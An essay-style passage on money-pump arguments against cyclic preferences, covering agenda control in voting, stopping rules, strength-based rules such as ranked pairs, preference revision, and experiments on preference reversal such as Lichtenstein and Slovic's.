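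Gustafsson and Rabinowicz designed the Upfront Money Pump, in which the agent pays a dollar at the start to keep what it has, to exploit foresight more directly. Critics of backward induction ask why an agent should trust itself to choose rationally after it has made an irrational choice. The Upfront Money Pump avoids this objection, unlike Rabinowicz's persistent trader, because every choice that backward induction recommends ends the trading. If the agent will always pay one cent more for the option it prefers, however much it has already spent, a longer version with falling prices takes more than a million dollars from it in a single trade and leaves its preference cycle intact.

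### Letting someone else set the order

Political scientists have studied a similar kind of power in committees. Suppose three colleagues are choosing one of the three sets of plates for their office kitchen. Their rankings are A≻B≻C, B≻C≻A and C≻A≻B. No individual ranking contains a cycle, but the majority prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, each by two votes to one. They vote on two sets first and then put the winner against the remaining one, as many legislatures do. If they start with A and B, A wins and then loses to C. If they start with B and C, B wins and then loses to A. If they start with C and A, C wins and then loses to B. The last option introduced always wins, because the only option that could beat it has already lost.

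Whoever sets the order can therefore choose the plates. *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (McKelvey, 1979) extends this to votes on policies that differ in several dimensions. Under fairly weak assumptions about what the voters want, a suitable series of pairwise votes can lead from almost any policy to almost any other. The series can even end at a policy that every voter likes less than some available alternative.

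Feld, Grofman and Miller (1989) describe limits on this power in *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games*. The person setting the order must know how people will vote, and the voters must act even on very slight preferences. Moving from a central policy to an extreme one may take an impractically long series of votes. Parliamentary rules often require the existing arrangement to enter the voting last, so the result is either that arrangement or something that beats it. If the office already has set A, the organiser can get A or C under such a rule, but not B.

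Voters who look ahead are harder to steer in general, but in a cycle of three the order still decides the winner. Suppose A meets B first and C comes last. The colleagues can see that in the final vote A would lose to C and B would beat C. The first vote is then effectively a choice between C and B, so the majority backs B, and B wins. When voters look ahead, the winner is the option that beats the last one introduced. An organiser who wants C and expects the others to think ahead should therefore bring in A last.

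The person setting the order may not need to know what the voters prefer. Curello and Sinander prove this for ranking by binding answers. Suppose the crafty advisor wants the leader to rank B first. He asks the leader to compare A with C, and then B with the winner. With the cycle at issue, the leader chooses C over A and then B over C. Transitivity puts B above A, so the advisor never has to ask about that pair, where the leader would have chosen A. The same procedure could put A or C first instead. Curello and Sinander show that a general version of it does as well as the advisor could have done with full knowledge of the leader's preferences. He still can't obtain every ranking. If he wants B≻A≻C, he can get B to the top, but he has to accept C above A, because his own ranking would reverse two of the cycle's three preferences.

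These results about committees can also apply to one person. Rabinowicz describes an agent that compares options in several respects and prefers whichever is better in more of them. With a hundred options and a hundred respects, its preferences can form a cycle in which each option is better than the next in ninety-nine respects. The three colleagues could likewise be three standards by which the prize-winner judges plates. Suppose she also faces the options as the committee does, so that she starts with A and the trader offers her each of the other sets once. If he offers B and then C, she refuses B and ends up with C. If he offers C first, she accepts it and then trades it for B.

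### Refusing, having a policy and changing one's mind

An agent that refuses a trade often doesn't change its preferences to match. When the prize-winner refuses to buy A back, she may have had enough of trading for today, or she may have adopted a policy of refusing any trade that would complete a cycle. Neither repairs her preferences unless she also comes to prefer B to A.

A single refusal gives the agent little protection, because the trader can make the same offer again. A standing policy protects the agent as long as the agent follows it, but can leave the cycle in place. More generally, *On money pumps* (2001) shows that behavior can be invulnerable to money pumps even if it satisfies none of the standard consistency conditions. An agent that never loses money to a trader may therefore still lack a consistent ranking.

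Most money-pump arguments assume that the agent never drops a preference. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz take the agent's preferences to be stable throughout the trading. Dougherty does the same in *A Deluxe Money Pump*. His example is a person with a pint each of vanilla, strawberry and chocolate ice cream, who prefers to accept each swap whatever she does about the others, provided that her choices do not alter her later preferences. Dougherty defends this condition by arguing that the dispute is about whether a person may rationally hold such preferences stably. The condition is reasonable for his purpose, but arguments that assume stable preferences cannot show which preference an agent will give up.

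Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* also assumes decision-tree separability, the principle that a rational choice depends only on what still lies ahead. Of the four stopping rules, only foresight satisfies this principle, because a refusal to buy back an earlier option, a loss limit and a binding answer all depend on the past. The LessWrong question *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* objects that the principle leaves agents with no memory, which seems too restrictive for real agents. The objection is a good one if the aim is to predict what an agent will do, since people and machines can keep track of what they have spent.

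An agent can avoid order dependence by choosing from the whole set of options and sticking to that choice. Suppose the prize-winner considers all three sets together and decides on B. If she starts with A, she makes two trades and stops. If she starts with C, she makes one trade, and if she starts with B, she makes none. In every case she refuses A while holding B, so she always overrules A≻B. Rabinowicz calls a cycle benign if the agent can make a reasonable choice from the whole set, and vicious if it cannot. An agent with a vicious cycle therefore has no reasonable choice to plan for. An agent with a benign cycle and enough self-control can reach the same result from any starting point, as long as the offers allow it. But it needs some reason to settle on B, and the pairwise preferences cannot provide one, because each option is preferred to one of the others and ranked below the other.

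Policies and preferences can also be hard to tell apart. In McClennen's account of resolute choice, as Rabinowicz presents it, adopting a plan changes how the agent evaluates its later options. A prize-winner who plans to stop at B prefers A less three dollars to B less two when she makes the plan, but after two trades she judges B to be the better choice, so she doesn't have to force herself to refuse A. Her new judgment still depends on the plan, and without it she might go back to preferring A.

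A simple test to separate these cases is to offer the agent the same pair again when it has no memory of the earlier trades or of any plan it made about them. It should own neither option, pay no fee, and know that no further offers will follow. If the prize-winner now chooses A over B, her preference has survived, and she was only refusing a trade or following a policy. If she chooses B, her preference has probably changed. Repeating the choice several times would help rule out chance, and comparing her with someone who never traded would show whether the trading caused the change. The other two pairs need the same test, since she has repaired her preferences only if all her choices now fit one ranking.

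Each of the four stopping rules would fail this test unless the agent's preferences also changed. An agent that won't buy back an earlier option has to remember what it has held. One with a loss limit has to remember what it has spent, and one that treats its answers as binding has to remember them. An agent with foresight needs no memory, but it takes the option it prefers when no other choice will follow. Clearing the agent's memory and removing the later offers therefore brings back the whole cycle. An experimenter can only approximate these conditions with people, for example by waiting until they have forgotten the details, but a new session may be enough for some AI agents.

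### Agents that value the sequence

There may also have been no cycle to repair. Someone who pays to have winter tyres fitted every autumn and summer tyres every spring ends each year with the same tyres and less money. She isn't a money pump, because she wants winter tyres in winter and summer tyres in summer. Omohundro's driver, who keeps circling between Memphis, New York and Chicago, might be similar. If she enjoys travelling between cities, her preferences are about whole journeys, and she may rank those consistently.

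*How vicious are cycles of intransitive choice?* (1988) identifies related cases in which an option's value depends on what the agent turned down to get it, and concludes that the usual money-pump argument does not apply to them. A prize-winner might be glad to pay a dollar for A when the alternative is B, but resent paying for A when she could have kept it for nothing. To her these are different outcomes, even though she gets the same plates.

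Broome's worry about splitting options too freely also applies here. A comment under *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* mentions AI safety researcher Rohin Shah's point that an agent whose utility function covers entire histories of the universe can behave in any way and still be maximising utility. *Money-Pump Arguments* responds with a rule that counts two outcomes as the same if rationality requires the agent to be indifferent between them. It then argues that it would be irrational to care whether one could have kept A for free. The rule excludes the prize-winner's resentment only if this further argument succeeds, and many people do mind paying for what they could have had for nothing. The rule also concerns what agents ought to care about, which may differ from what a particular agent does care about.

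Questions about the agent's actual preferences can be more informative. An experimenter could ask the prize-winner to choose between keeping A for free and paying three dollars to trade all the way round and back to A. If she would rather go round, she values the trading itself. He could also replace the plates with vouchers for a set that will arrive next month, so that she can't use the sets along the way. If she still pays for each swap and dislikes the thought of having gone round, her preferences about the plates themselves form a cycle. Similarly, he could ask the driver where she would like to spend the rest of the year, comparing two cities at a time, with no more driving.

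If her answers to that question form a ranking, she has not dropped any preference when she finally parks in Chicago. She may just be tired of driving, and there is no reason to expect her to prefer Chicago to New York now.

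## When strength of preference decides instead

The pumps in the previous section mostly used fees below all three margins. If one preference is much weaker than the other two, a fee can exceed that preference's margin while staying below the others. The agent then refuses the same trade wherever it starts, and the order of offers doesn't seem to matter.

### A fixed fee

Suppose the prize-winner would pay up to $5 to swap A for C, $3 to swap C for B, and $1 to swap B for A. The trader charges $2 for every swap. If she starts with A, she swaps it for C and then swaps C for B, but refuses to pay $2 to return to A. If she starts with C, she swaps it for B and stops. If she starts with B, she never trades. She always ends with B, and her starting option affects only what she pays, which is $4 from A, $2 from C and nothing from B. An observer who knows her margins and the fee can predict which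 option she will end with, without knowing which set she won or what stopping rule she follows.

The prediction holds only for some fees.

| Fee per swap | Starts with A | Starts with B | Starts with C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $1 | Accepts every swap | Accepts every swap | Accepts every swap |
| Between $1 and $3 | Ends with B | Ends with B | Ends with B |
| Between $3 and $5 | Ends with C | Ends with B | Ends with C |
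| Over $5 | Ends with A | Ends with B | Ends with C |

A fixed fee leads to the same option from every starting point only if it lies between the smallest margin and the next smallest. If the fee is 50 cents, every swap is worth it to her, so her final option again depends on the stopping rule. If the fee is $4, she could stop at either of two options, depending on where she starts.

Effort can have the same effect as a trader's fee. If she would pay $2 to avoid carrying plates across town, she will still swap as far as B and stop there, even when the swaps themselves are free. Strength of preference is therefore more likely to decide the outcome when switching is a nuisance than when it is almost effortless.

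At a fee of $2, she refuses A because it isn't worth the price, but she would still choose it over B if both were free. So the margins predict which set she ends up with, but they don't predict that she drops a preference.

### Prices that follow the margins

A trader who knows her margins can charge her $4.99 for C, $2.99 for B and 99 cents for A. She accepts all three offers and is back where she started, $8.97 poorer. If he charged the same fee for every swap, it could be at most 99 cents, because she would refuse to pay more for A. He would then earn only $2.97 a round. If he doesn't know her margins, he can raise each price until she refuses and then lower it.

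He can also pay her to make a swap that she would refuse for free. Suppose each swap takes her $2 worth of effort. He charges $2.99 for C and 99 cents for B, then pays her $1.01 to take A. Each swap still leaves her slightly better off by her own standards, and he makes $2.97 a round. A trader who can vary his prices needs only the sum of the margins to exceed the total cost of the swaps, whereas one who charges a fixed fee is stopped by her weakest preference.

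A little algebra shows why the sum matters. Let v_A, v_B and v_C be any money values for the three sets. If these values explained her margins, C would be worth $5 more than A, B would be worth $3 more than C, and A would be worth $1 more than B. The gaps between her margins and the differences in value add up to

[5 − (v_C − v_A)] + [3 − (v_B − v_C)] + [1 − (v_A − v_B)] = 9.

The values cancel, so the total is $9 whatever values we choose.

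*Revealed preference with optimal transport* (Lanier, Polisson and Quah, 2024) proves a related result about shoppers. In its example, a consumer buys one unit of the first good and two of the second when the first costs $1 a unit and the second $2. When the prices are swapped, she buys two of the first and one of the second. She spends $5 each time, although the other bundle would have cost $4. A trader who sells her the bundle she wants and buys the cheaper one on each occasion makes $2 and ends with the same stock of goods. The paper measures utility as the money value of a bundle to the consumer minus what she pays, and wasted utility as the shortfall between her purchase and the best one available. It shows that the most a trader can make from a series of purchases equals the total wasted utility under the utility function that makes that total smallest.

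Reversing one preference can therefore remove the cycle without stopping the losses. Suppose the prize-winner now prefers B to A by a dollar, but her other margins stay the same. Her ranking of the plates, B≻C≻A, is consistent. The trader can still charge her $4.99 to swap A for C and $2.99 to swap C for B, then pay her $1.01 to take A back, and keep $6.97. C is worth $5 more to her than A, and B $3 more than C, so to stop this she must value B at $8 more than A. That moves her margin for the pair by $9, from $1 in favour of A to $8 in favour of B.

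The other two repairs also require a $9 change in her margins. If she drops B≻C, she must come to value C at $6 more than B, and if she drops C≻A, she must come to value A at $4 more than C. Dropping the weakest preference therefore changes her margins as much as dropping the strongest.

### Keeping the strongest preferences

A rule that singles out the weakest link has to consider something else, such as the strength of the preferences given up. Voting theorists have worked out several such rules for elections in which majority preferences form a cycle. Tideman (1987) proposed the ranked-pairs method in *Independence of Clones as a Criterion for Voting Rules*. The method lists the pairs of candidates from the largest majority to the smallest, then accepts each result in turn unless it conflicts with those already accepted.

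If the prize-winner can see all her preferences at once, she can use the same method with her margins in place of majorities. She accepts C≻A first and B≻C second. Together they put B above A, so she drops A≻B and is left with B≻C≻A. This resembles the case of the leader whose answers were binding, except that the strengths now determine the order of the questions, so the crafty advisor has lost his power. The result is the same whichever set she holds and whichever offer comes first.

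*Escaping Arrow's Theorem* (2021) uses margins of 5, 3 and 1 to illustrate another voting rule, Split Cycle, which discards the weakest majority in every cycle. *Split Cycle* (2020) measures a cycle's incoherence by its smallest margin, because ignoring all majorities up to that size breaks the cycle. A fixed fee breaks a preference cycle in much the same way. By this measure the prize-winner's incoherence is $1, but a trader who can vary his prices would put it at $9.

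Ranked pairs, Split Cycle and several related methods use only the order of the margins, as Holliday, Mossé and colleagues (2025) note in *Stable Voting and the Splitting of Cycles*. An agent could therefore apply them if it knew which of its preferences were stronger but not by how much.

Other rules based on strength can give different results. In *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008) score the options so that the differences between scores match the margins as closely as possible, minimizing the sum of squared errors. They point out that the "voters" may be abstract, such as several criteria for judging the same options. In a cycle of three, the method subtracts a third of the margins' sum from each margin. The prize-winner's margins of $5 for C over A, $3 for B over C and $1 for A over B become $2, $0 and −$2, so B and C tie for first place.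 If her margin for B over C were $2 instead, the method would rank C≻B≻A and drop two preferences, while ranked pairs would still give B≻C≻A.

Adding an option can also change the ranking. Suppose the trader offers a fourth set that is almost identical to A, with the same margins as A. The least-squares method now puts C above B, because C wins a second comparison by $5 and B loses a second one by $1. Ranked pairs still puts B first. Tideman designed his rule to withstand such near-copies, which he called clones.

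With four options, keeping the strongest preference can require dropping others whose combined strength is greater. Suppose the agent in the earlier cycle A≻B≻C≻D≻A also prefers A to C and B to D. The strengths are 10 for D over A, 9 for A over B, 8 for B over C, 7 for C over D, 6 for B over D and 2 for A over C. Ranked pairs accepts the first three, which give D≻A≻B≻C, and drops C≻D and B≻D, whose combined strength is 13. Dropping only D≻A would also have broken the cycle, and its strength is 10.

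A rule that gives up as little total strength as possible would drop D≻A. Dean and Martin (2011), in *Testing for Rationality with Consumption Data*, use such a rule to measure how consistently people shop. If a household buys one bundle when another is available for $5 less, Dean and Martin give that preference a strength of 5. They then break every cycle by removing preferences with the smallest possible total strength. In two years of grocery purchases by 977 households in the Denver area, the preferences removed were worth an average of 0.16% of a household's spending. That low figure is less impressive given that the figure for simulated households choosing at random was only 0.45%. Dean and Martin describe the strengths as an input to their measure and say that other weights could be used.

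### Near-ties, shifting margins and missing scales

When two margins are almost equal, a tiny change can move an option from first place to last. With margins of $5 for C over A, $1.01 for B over C and $1 for A over B, ranked pairs drops A≻B and puts B first. If the last two margins swap places, it drops B≻C and puts B last. A fixed fee hardly helps, since it leads to B from every start only if it falls between $1 and $1.01.

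Margins also vary from day to day. Suppose a person's reported margins vary independently and normally around their averages, with a standard deviation of $1. If the averages are $3 for B over C and $1 for A over B, a single measurement of each will put them in the wrong order about 8% of the time. If the averages are $1.20 and $1, this rises to about 44%, so a prediction based on those measurements is little better than chance.

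When preferences are exactly tied in strength, Tideman considers every way of breaking the tie and counts each candidate who wins under at least one of them as a joint winner. If A≻B and B≻C were equally strong and C≻A were stronger, B and C would both win. Zavist and Tideman (1989) later added a rule for choosing one way to break ties, in *Complete independence of clones in the ranked pairs rule*. An agent with tied preferences would also need such a rule, and it could easily be the order of offers.

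The margins may also depend on how someone asks about them. If the trader asks the prize-winner how much he would have to pay her to swap back, instead of how much she would pay for each improvement, she might ask for $5 to give up C for A, $2 to give up B for C, and $4 to give up A for B. B≻C is now the weakest, and dropping it leaves C≻A≻B. Earlier questions can also change the margins. If questions about storage have just reminded her how small her cupboards are, the ten spare plates may be worth 50 cents to her instead of $5, which makes C≻A the weakest. She would still be following a rule based on strength, but the order of the questions would determine the strengths.

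Even if the strengths of someone's preferences are stable, they may lack a common scale. She might be willing to pay $5 to get C instead of A, wait three weeks to get B instead of C, and walk a mile to get A instead of B. She can rank these preferences by strength only if she has some rate of exchange between money, waiting and walking. Numerical scores do not remove the problem, because people can compare them in more than one way. Jiang and colleagues note that different disciplines have measured the degree of a preference by the difference between two scores, by their ratio, or only by which is higher.

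| Preference | Scores | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| C≻A | 15 and 10 | 5 | 1.5 |
| B≻C | 5 and 2 | 3 | 2.5 |
| A≻B | 2 and 1 | 1 | 2 |

If strength is measured by difference, A≻B is the weakest preference, and dropping it gives B≻C≻A. If it is measured by ratio, C≻A is the weakest, and dropping it gives A≻B≻C, so A ranks first instead of last.

Economists face a related problem when they compare how consistent different people's choices are. In *Measuring Rationality*, Allen and Rehbeck (2019) found that the correlations between consistency and characteristics such as education and income can change sign when consistency is measured in dollars instead of percentages of spending. Experimental data were less sensitive to this. These results concern differences between people, not the links in one person's cycle, but they show that the choice of units can change the direction of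 a result as well as its size.

### Entrenched beliefs and preferences

People who revise inconsistent beliefs face a similar choice. Suppose someone believes that a shop opens every Sunday and that today is Sunday, and then finds the shop closed. Logic requires her to give up at least one of these beliefs, but it doesn't determine which.

The most influential theory of such changes is the AGM model, published in 1985 by Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) explains that removing a belief in this model starts with every part of the person's beliefs that is as large as it can be without implying the belief she is giving up. A selection function picks the best of these parts, and she keeps the beliefs that all the selected parts share. The central theorem states that a method of removing beliefs satisfies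 six basic conditions exactly when it works this way for some selection function. Any selection function meets these conditions, so the theorem does not determine whether she gives up her belief about the shop or her belief about the day.

Gärdenfors proposed giving up the least entrenched beliefs first, where a belief's entrenchment reflects how useful it is in inquiry or deliberation. A law of nature, for example, is usually more entrenched than a report of a single fact, because it explains more. If a person has to give up "p and q" and p is less entrenched, she drops p and keeps q. If they are equally entrenched, she drops both. Adding two conditions to the original six makes the model equivalent to choosing by entrenchment, but these conditions also do not determine which beliefs are more entrenched.

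The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson has applied similar tools to preferences. In his approach, an agent that acquires a new preference changes the rest of its ranking as little as possible. This does not always determine the new ranking. In the earlier mustard example, someone who ranks A≻B≻C comes to prefer C to A. She can move to C≻A≻B or B≻C≻A by reversing two of her three pairwise preferences, whereas C≻B≻A would reverse all three. Minimal change rules out C≻B≻A but leaves the other two tied. Hansson therefore lets the input include priorities, which mark some alternatives as looser than others, so that preferences about them change first.

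In *An AGM Approach to Revising Preferences*, Haret and Wallner (2021) assign priorities to the comparisons themselves. In their example, the agent again starts with A≻B≻C and must accept C≻A. If A≻B has priority over B≻C, the agent keeps A≻B and ends with C≻A≻B. If B≻C has priority, it ends with B≻C≻A. If neither has priority, it gives up both and keeps only C≻A. Haret and Wallner prove that revision satisfies their conditions exactly when a ranking of the comparisons can represent it. They say they aim to make the choice coherent, not to prescribe which choice is right.

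The order in which preferences arrive still matters in their model, because the agent has to accept the new one. Suppose the prize-winner's margins serve as the priorities. If C≻A or B≻C is her newest preference, she keeps it and drops A≻B, the weakest of the three. But if A≻B is the newest, she must keep it, so she drops B≻C, the weaker of the other two. Some models of belief revision let an agent reject new information, and such an agent could drop A≻B in every case.

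A preference's entrenchment can also differ from its margin. Someone may pay only a few cents extra for free-range eggs and still be very reluctant to stop preferring them. A rule that drops the least entrenched preference could therefore keep this one and drop one worth several dollars.

*An Axiomatic Approach to Revising Preferences* (2022) describes someone who keeps a preference for an arthouse film over a biopic and gives up another preference. It infers that the first preference was more intense because the person was more reluctant to give it up. This is a reasonable way to interpret a choice already made. But if the only evidence that a preference was weak is that the agent dropped it, then the claim that agents drop their weakest preferences is circular and can't predict which one they will drop.

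To make a real prediction, an observer has to measure the strengths beforehand. He could ask the prize-winner for her three margins, predict that she will drop A≻B, and see which preferences survive once she has settled on a ranking. If his predictions were right for many people, he would have good evidence that strength decides which preference gives way.

Coherence theorems cannot replace that measurement. While the prize-winner's preferences form a cycle, she has no utilities that could show which preference is weakest. Once she drops one, her new utilities will fit the new ranking whether the dropped preference was worth $1 or $5 to her.

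## What people change when their inconsistencies are exploited

### An interview in 1968

In May 1968 the psychologist Sarah Lichtenstein ran a money pump on a male college student who had just finished an experiment on gambling, then asked him what he would change. His answers were about two bets that paid out in points. Decision Research's *Interview Conducted by Dr. Sarah Lichtenstein* has a recording of part of the half-hour conversation, and the transcript that Lichtenstein and Slovic later published shows which answers he was willing to reconsider.

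| | Chance of winning | Wins | Otherwise loses | His three prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet A | 11 in 36 | 1,600 | 150 | 500, 650, 550 |
| Bet B | 35 in 36 | 400 | 100 | 400, 400, 400 |

The two bets are worth almost the same on average, 385 points for Bet A and 386 for Bet B. The student chose Bet B all three times he saw them together, but he priced Bet A higher every time he priced them separately.

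At first he said he would certainly keep his price for Bet B and might move his price of 550 for Bet A by 25 or 50 points. Lichtenstein pointed out that he had put the higher price on the bet he didn't want to play. He found this "kind of strange", but it didn't bother him. He liked Bet B because he was nearly sure to win, and he had priced it at 400 because it couldn't pay more than that. When she suggested lowering his price for Bet A to less than 400, he refused because the bet was worth more than that to him.

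He then agreed to buy Bet A from her for 550 points, swap it for Bet B, and sell Bet B back to her for 401 points, which left her 149 points ahead. He noticed before the last trade that he was losing money, and he accepted that she could repeat the round indefinitely.

He now thought he might change his price of 550 points for Bet A and leave his price for Bet B alone. Lichtenstein told him he would have to lower it to 399 or less. He answered that this would only make him look rational, since he wouldn't really part with the bet for 399 points. He then wondered whether he should choose Bet A instead, but when she asked which bet he would be happier playing, he said Bet B, and she gave up. The money pump had made him doubt his price for Bet A, and briefly his choice, but by the end of the transcript he had not changed any of his answers.

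### A cycle that includes money

Psychologists and economists call this pattern preference reversal. A typical experiment pairs a P bet, which offers a high chance of a modest prize, with a $ bet, which offers a low chance of a large one. Many people choose the P bet but put a higher price on the $ bet. Loomes and Li note that choosing the $ bet but putting a higher price on the P bet is relatively rare.

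The student's choice and prices form a cycle if we add a sum of money between his two prices, such as 500 points. His price of 550 implies that he prefers the $ bet to 500 points. His price of 400 implies that he prefers 500 points to the P bet. And he chose the P bet over the $ bet. Together these give

$ bet ≻ 500 points ≻ P bet ≻ $ bet.

He could repair this by reversing any one link. Reversing his choice would mean playing the $ bet. The other two repairs would change a price, either lowering the $ bet's below 400 or raising the P bet's above 550. The last is barely an option, because nobody who understands a bet with a top prize of 400 points would prefer it to 500 points. The three links in the plates cycle were formally interchangeable, but here what the options offer makes one link very unlikely to be reversed.

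A small change in price does not break the cycle either. If the student had cut his price for the $ bet to 500 points, he would still have had a cycle through 450 points. The 25- or 50-point change he first offered would have made the money pump less profitable without stopping it.

### How people respond to having it pointed out

The student was not unusual. In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) asked 173 male undergraduates to choose between bets in 12 pairs and later to name the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. Lichtenstein and Slovic give results for six of the pairs, which had no bets in common, and say that the other six came out almost the same. In those six, 127 of the students priced the $ bet higher every time they had chosen the P bet. On a scale from 1 for a slight preference to 4 for a very strong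 one, people who chose the P bet rated their preference at 3.10 on average when their prices contradicted it and 3.06 when their prices agreed, so they were not choosing it out of near-indifference.

Lichtenstein and Slovic also tested 14 students individually, with careful instructions and real winnings. Eleven gave reversals, and the experimenter then interviewed them and pressed them to change their answers. Six changed at least one answer after a little persuasion, three did so only after the experimenter explained the money pump, and two refused to change anything. The student from 1968 was probably one of those two, since his bets match a pair from this experiment and Lichtenstein and Slovic offered readers a transcript of one of the refusals.

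Most of those who changed their answers did it before anyone mentioned a pump. They may have wanted to be consistent, or to satisfy a persistent interviewer. Lichtenstein and Slovic do not report whether these nine students changed their choices or their prices, which a test of order dependence would need.

They attribute the inconsistency to how people price an attractive bet. People start from the amount they could win and adjust downwards for the risk, but not far enough. This matters little for a P bet, which needs only a small adjustment, but leads people to overprice a $ bet. A choice between two bets has no such starting point. One participant said that he assessed the $ bet differently when he wasn't comparing it with anything. Another said that he used two different models for the two tasks and saw no need to change either.

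Economists were slow to accept the finding. David Grether and Charles Plott designed the experiments in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979) to discredit it, but they also found reversals. Braga's review of this research, *Preference Reversal* (2003), reports that the prices participants gave contradicted 56% of their choices of the P bet when they received a flat fee, and 70% when they played for real money.

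### Which answer is out of line

The student never chose directly between a bet and 500 points, so two of the preferences in his cycle are inferred from his prices. Amos Tversky, Paul Slovic and Daniel Kahneman (1990) also asked people to choose directly between bets and cash. Braga reports the results for 620 cases in which someone chose the P bet over the $ bet and the cash on offer lay between their prices for the two bets.

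| Choices involving the cash | Share of cases | What conflicts with the choices |
|---|---|---|
| Cash over both bets | 65.5% | Price of the $ bet |
| P bet over cash, cash over $ bet | 18.4% | Both prices |
| Both bets over cash | 6.1% | Price of the P bet |
| $ bet over cash, cash over P bet | 10.0% | Neither price, but the choices form a cycle |

Only a tenth of these people had a cycle in their choices. In 84% of cases, the person chose the cash over the $ bet, despite having priced the bet above the cash amount. Birnbaum and Schmidt (2010), in *Testing transitivity in choice under risk*, likewise found that they could explain choices among cash and bets of this kind without assuming any cycles.

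Preference reversal is therefore an imperfect model of the prize-winner's situation. Most people who show it seem to have a consistent ranking when they choose, plus one price that doesn't fit. If they lower the price of the $ bet, they may be correcting a poor estimate without giving up any preference that guides their choices. If so, the $ bet's price should change more often than the other two answers, whatever the order of the trades.

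### Money pumps with real losses

The experimenter in the 1971 interviews only described the pump, but Joyce Berg, John Dickhaut and John O'Brien (1985) used it to take participants' money. Their participants chose between the bets in six pairs, priced every bet, and then repeated both tasks. In one group, the experimenters put each participant through a round of trades for every pair in which his answers formed a cycle. For example, someone who chose the P bet but priced it at $3 and the $ bet at $5 lost $2 from a stake of $7. Braga gives the results for this group and for one that the experimenters did not exploit.

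| | Reversals per person, first run | Second run | Average gap between the two prices, first run | Second run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploited | 2.42 | 1.60 | $3.27 | $1.77 |
| Not exploited | 1.89 | 1.68 | $4.79 | $3.41 |

Braga concludes that being exploited makes people less inconsistent. Reversals fell more in the exploited group, but that group also started with more of them, and by the second run the two groups had almost the same number. The price gaps shrank in both groups, so practice alone had some effect.

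Yun-Peng Chu and Ruey-Ling Chu (1990) got a clearer result by using the money pump alone. Their 83 participants knew they would have to make any trade their answers implied. They saw one pair of bets at a time, said which bet they preferred, and named a fair price for each. If their answers were inconsistent, they went through a round of losing trades and then answered again about the same pair, repeating this until no trade could exploit them.

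With the first pair, 29 people reversed, and they took an average of 1.7 rounds to stop. Five of them reversed again with the second pair, and none did with the third. Another 11 people reversed for the first time with the second pair. By the third pair, the experimenters had exploited 40 people at least once. One of these 40 reversed with the third pair, compared with six of the 43 people who had never been exploited.

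This is good evidence that people quickly learn to give answers that a trader can't exploit, and that they apply the lesson to new bets. It is weaker evidence about their preferences because, as Braga points out, nobody in this experiment had any chance of playing the bets. A participant could avoid further losses by naming any two prices that matched his stated choice, or by changing the choice to match his prices, without caring which bet was better.

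What people learn from being exploited can also carry over to decisions that no trader could exploit. In *Rationality spillovers* (working paper 2001, journal version 2003), Cherry, Crocker and Shogren studied people who had faced a money pump in one set of gambles and then answered hypothetical questions about gambles whose prizes were experiences of nature, such as seeing a grizzly bear. People became more consistent in these answers too, although they could not lose money by being inconsistent. In *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept* (2007), Loomes, Starmer and Sugden say that this learning mainly lowers the price people put on the $ bet.

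Todd Cherry and Jason Shogren (2007) found similar effects when they only taught participants about money pumps with made-up examples. People who had encountered a money pump also tended to price other lotteries with a small chance of winning lower, including lotteries that were not part of any pair. They seem to have become warier of long shots in general, which would lower the price of the $ bet whether or not that price was the faulty answer.

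No exploitable offers followed the hypothetical questions, so they come close to meeting one part of the test proposed earlier for telling a changed preference from a refusal to trade. But the participants could still remember the money pump. In the experiments by Berg and colleagues and by Chu and Chu, the later tasks also came right after the earlier ones, so the results don't show whether the new consistency would have lasted a week.

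### The order of the trades

If people mainly lower their price for the $ bet, then something about that price makes them more likely to change it, and the order of the trades is not the only cause. But Lichtenstein, Berg and colleagues, and Chu and Chu all used the same order, selling the participant the $ bet, swapping it for the P bet, and then buying the P bet back. No study of preference reversal appears to have varied this order.

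We can still compare the result with what the stopping rules predict. Someone might refuse to return to anything he has already held, then change the answer he overruled by refusing. Which answer that is depends on what he held at the start.

| Starts with | Accepts | Refuses | Answer that changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points | Buying the $ bet, then swapping it for the P bet | Selling the P bet | Price of the P bet rises |
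| $ bet | Swapping it for the P bet, then selling that | Buying the $ bet back | Price of the $ bet falls |
| P bet | Selling it, then buying the $ bet | Swapping back to the P bet | Chooses the $ bet |

Participants in these experiments started with points or money, so this rule predicts a higher price for the P bet. Cherry and colleagues found mainly a lower price for the $ bet. This is only weak evidence against the rule, because the P bet's price had so little room to rise. But another rule based on order, that people resolve a conflict by revising their oldest commitment, does predict this result. The oldest commitment here was the first trade, in which participants paid too much for the $ bet.

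The results of Tversky and colleagues are more useful here because they involve no trades. The price people gave for the $ bet was already the answer most often inconsistent with their other choices. People would therefore probably lower this price even if the order were different, though the order could also have some effect.

The same finding would also fit the idea that people give up the preference they hold least firmly, if that is their price for the $ bet. This is plausible because any sensible price for a P bet lies in a narrow range below its prize, while the right price for a $ bet is much less certain. But to test the idea, researchers would have to measure how firmly people hold each answer before exploiting them, and the 1971 ratings covered only the choices, not the prices. The 1968 student did begin by offering to adjust his price for the $ bet, but even he would not lower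 it far enough to matter.

A direct test would give people the same cycle, randomly assign them to the three starting points, and ask them about all three links again afterwards. It would work better with three goods such as the plates, because no link would then have a price ceiling protecting it. The experiment would show order dependence in people if the link they dropped changed with the starting point, and would suggest that order has little effect if they dropped the same link from every starting point.

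### Markets without a money pump

Few people meet a trader who knows their preferences and exploits them through a cycle of trades. Loomes and colleagues observe that most people encounter such a transparent money pump only in confidence tricks, and suspect that simple habits, such as ignoring unsolicited offers, protect them. Someone with such a habit can keep an inconsistency for life. The inconsistency may also cost them very little. Glenn Harrison (1994) calculated that inconsistent answers in one earlier experiment cost participants an average of 0.64 cents per decision, although Braga argues that this leaves out much of the true cost.

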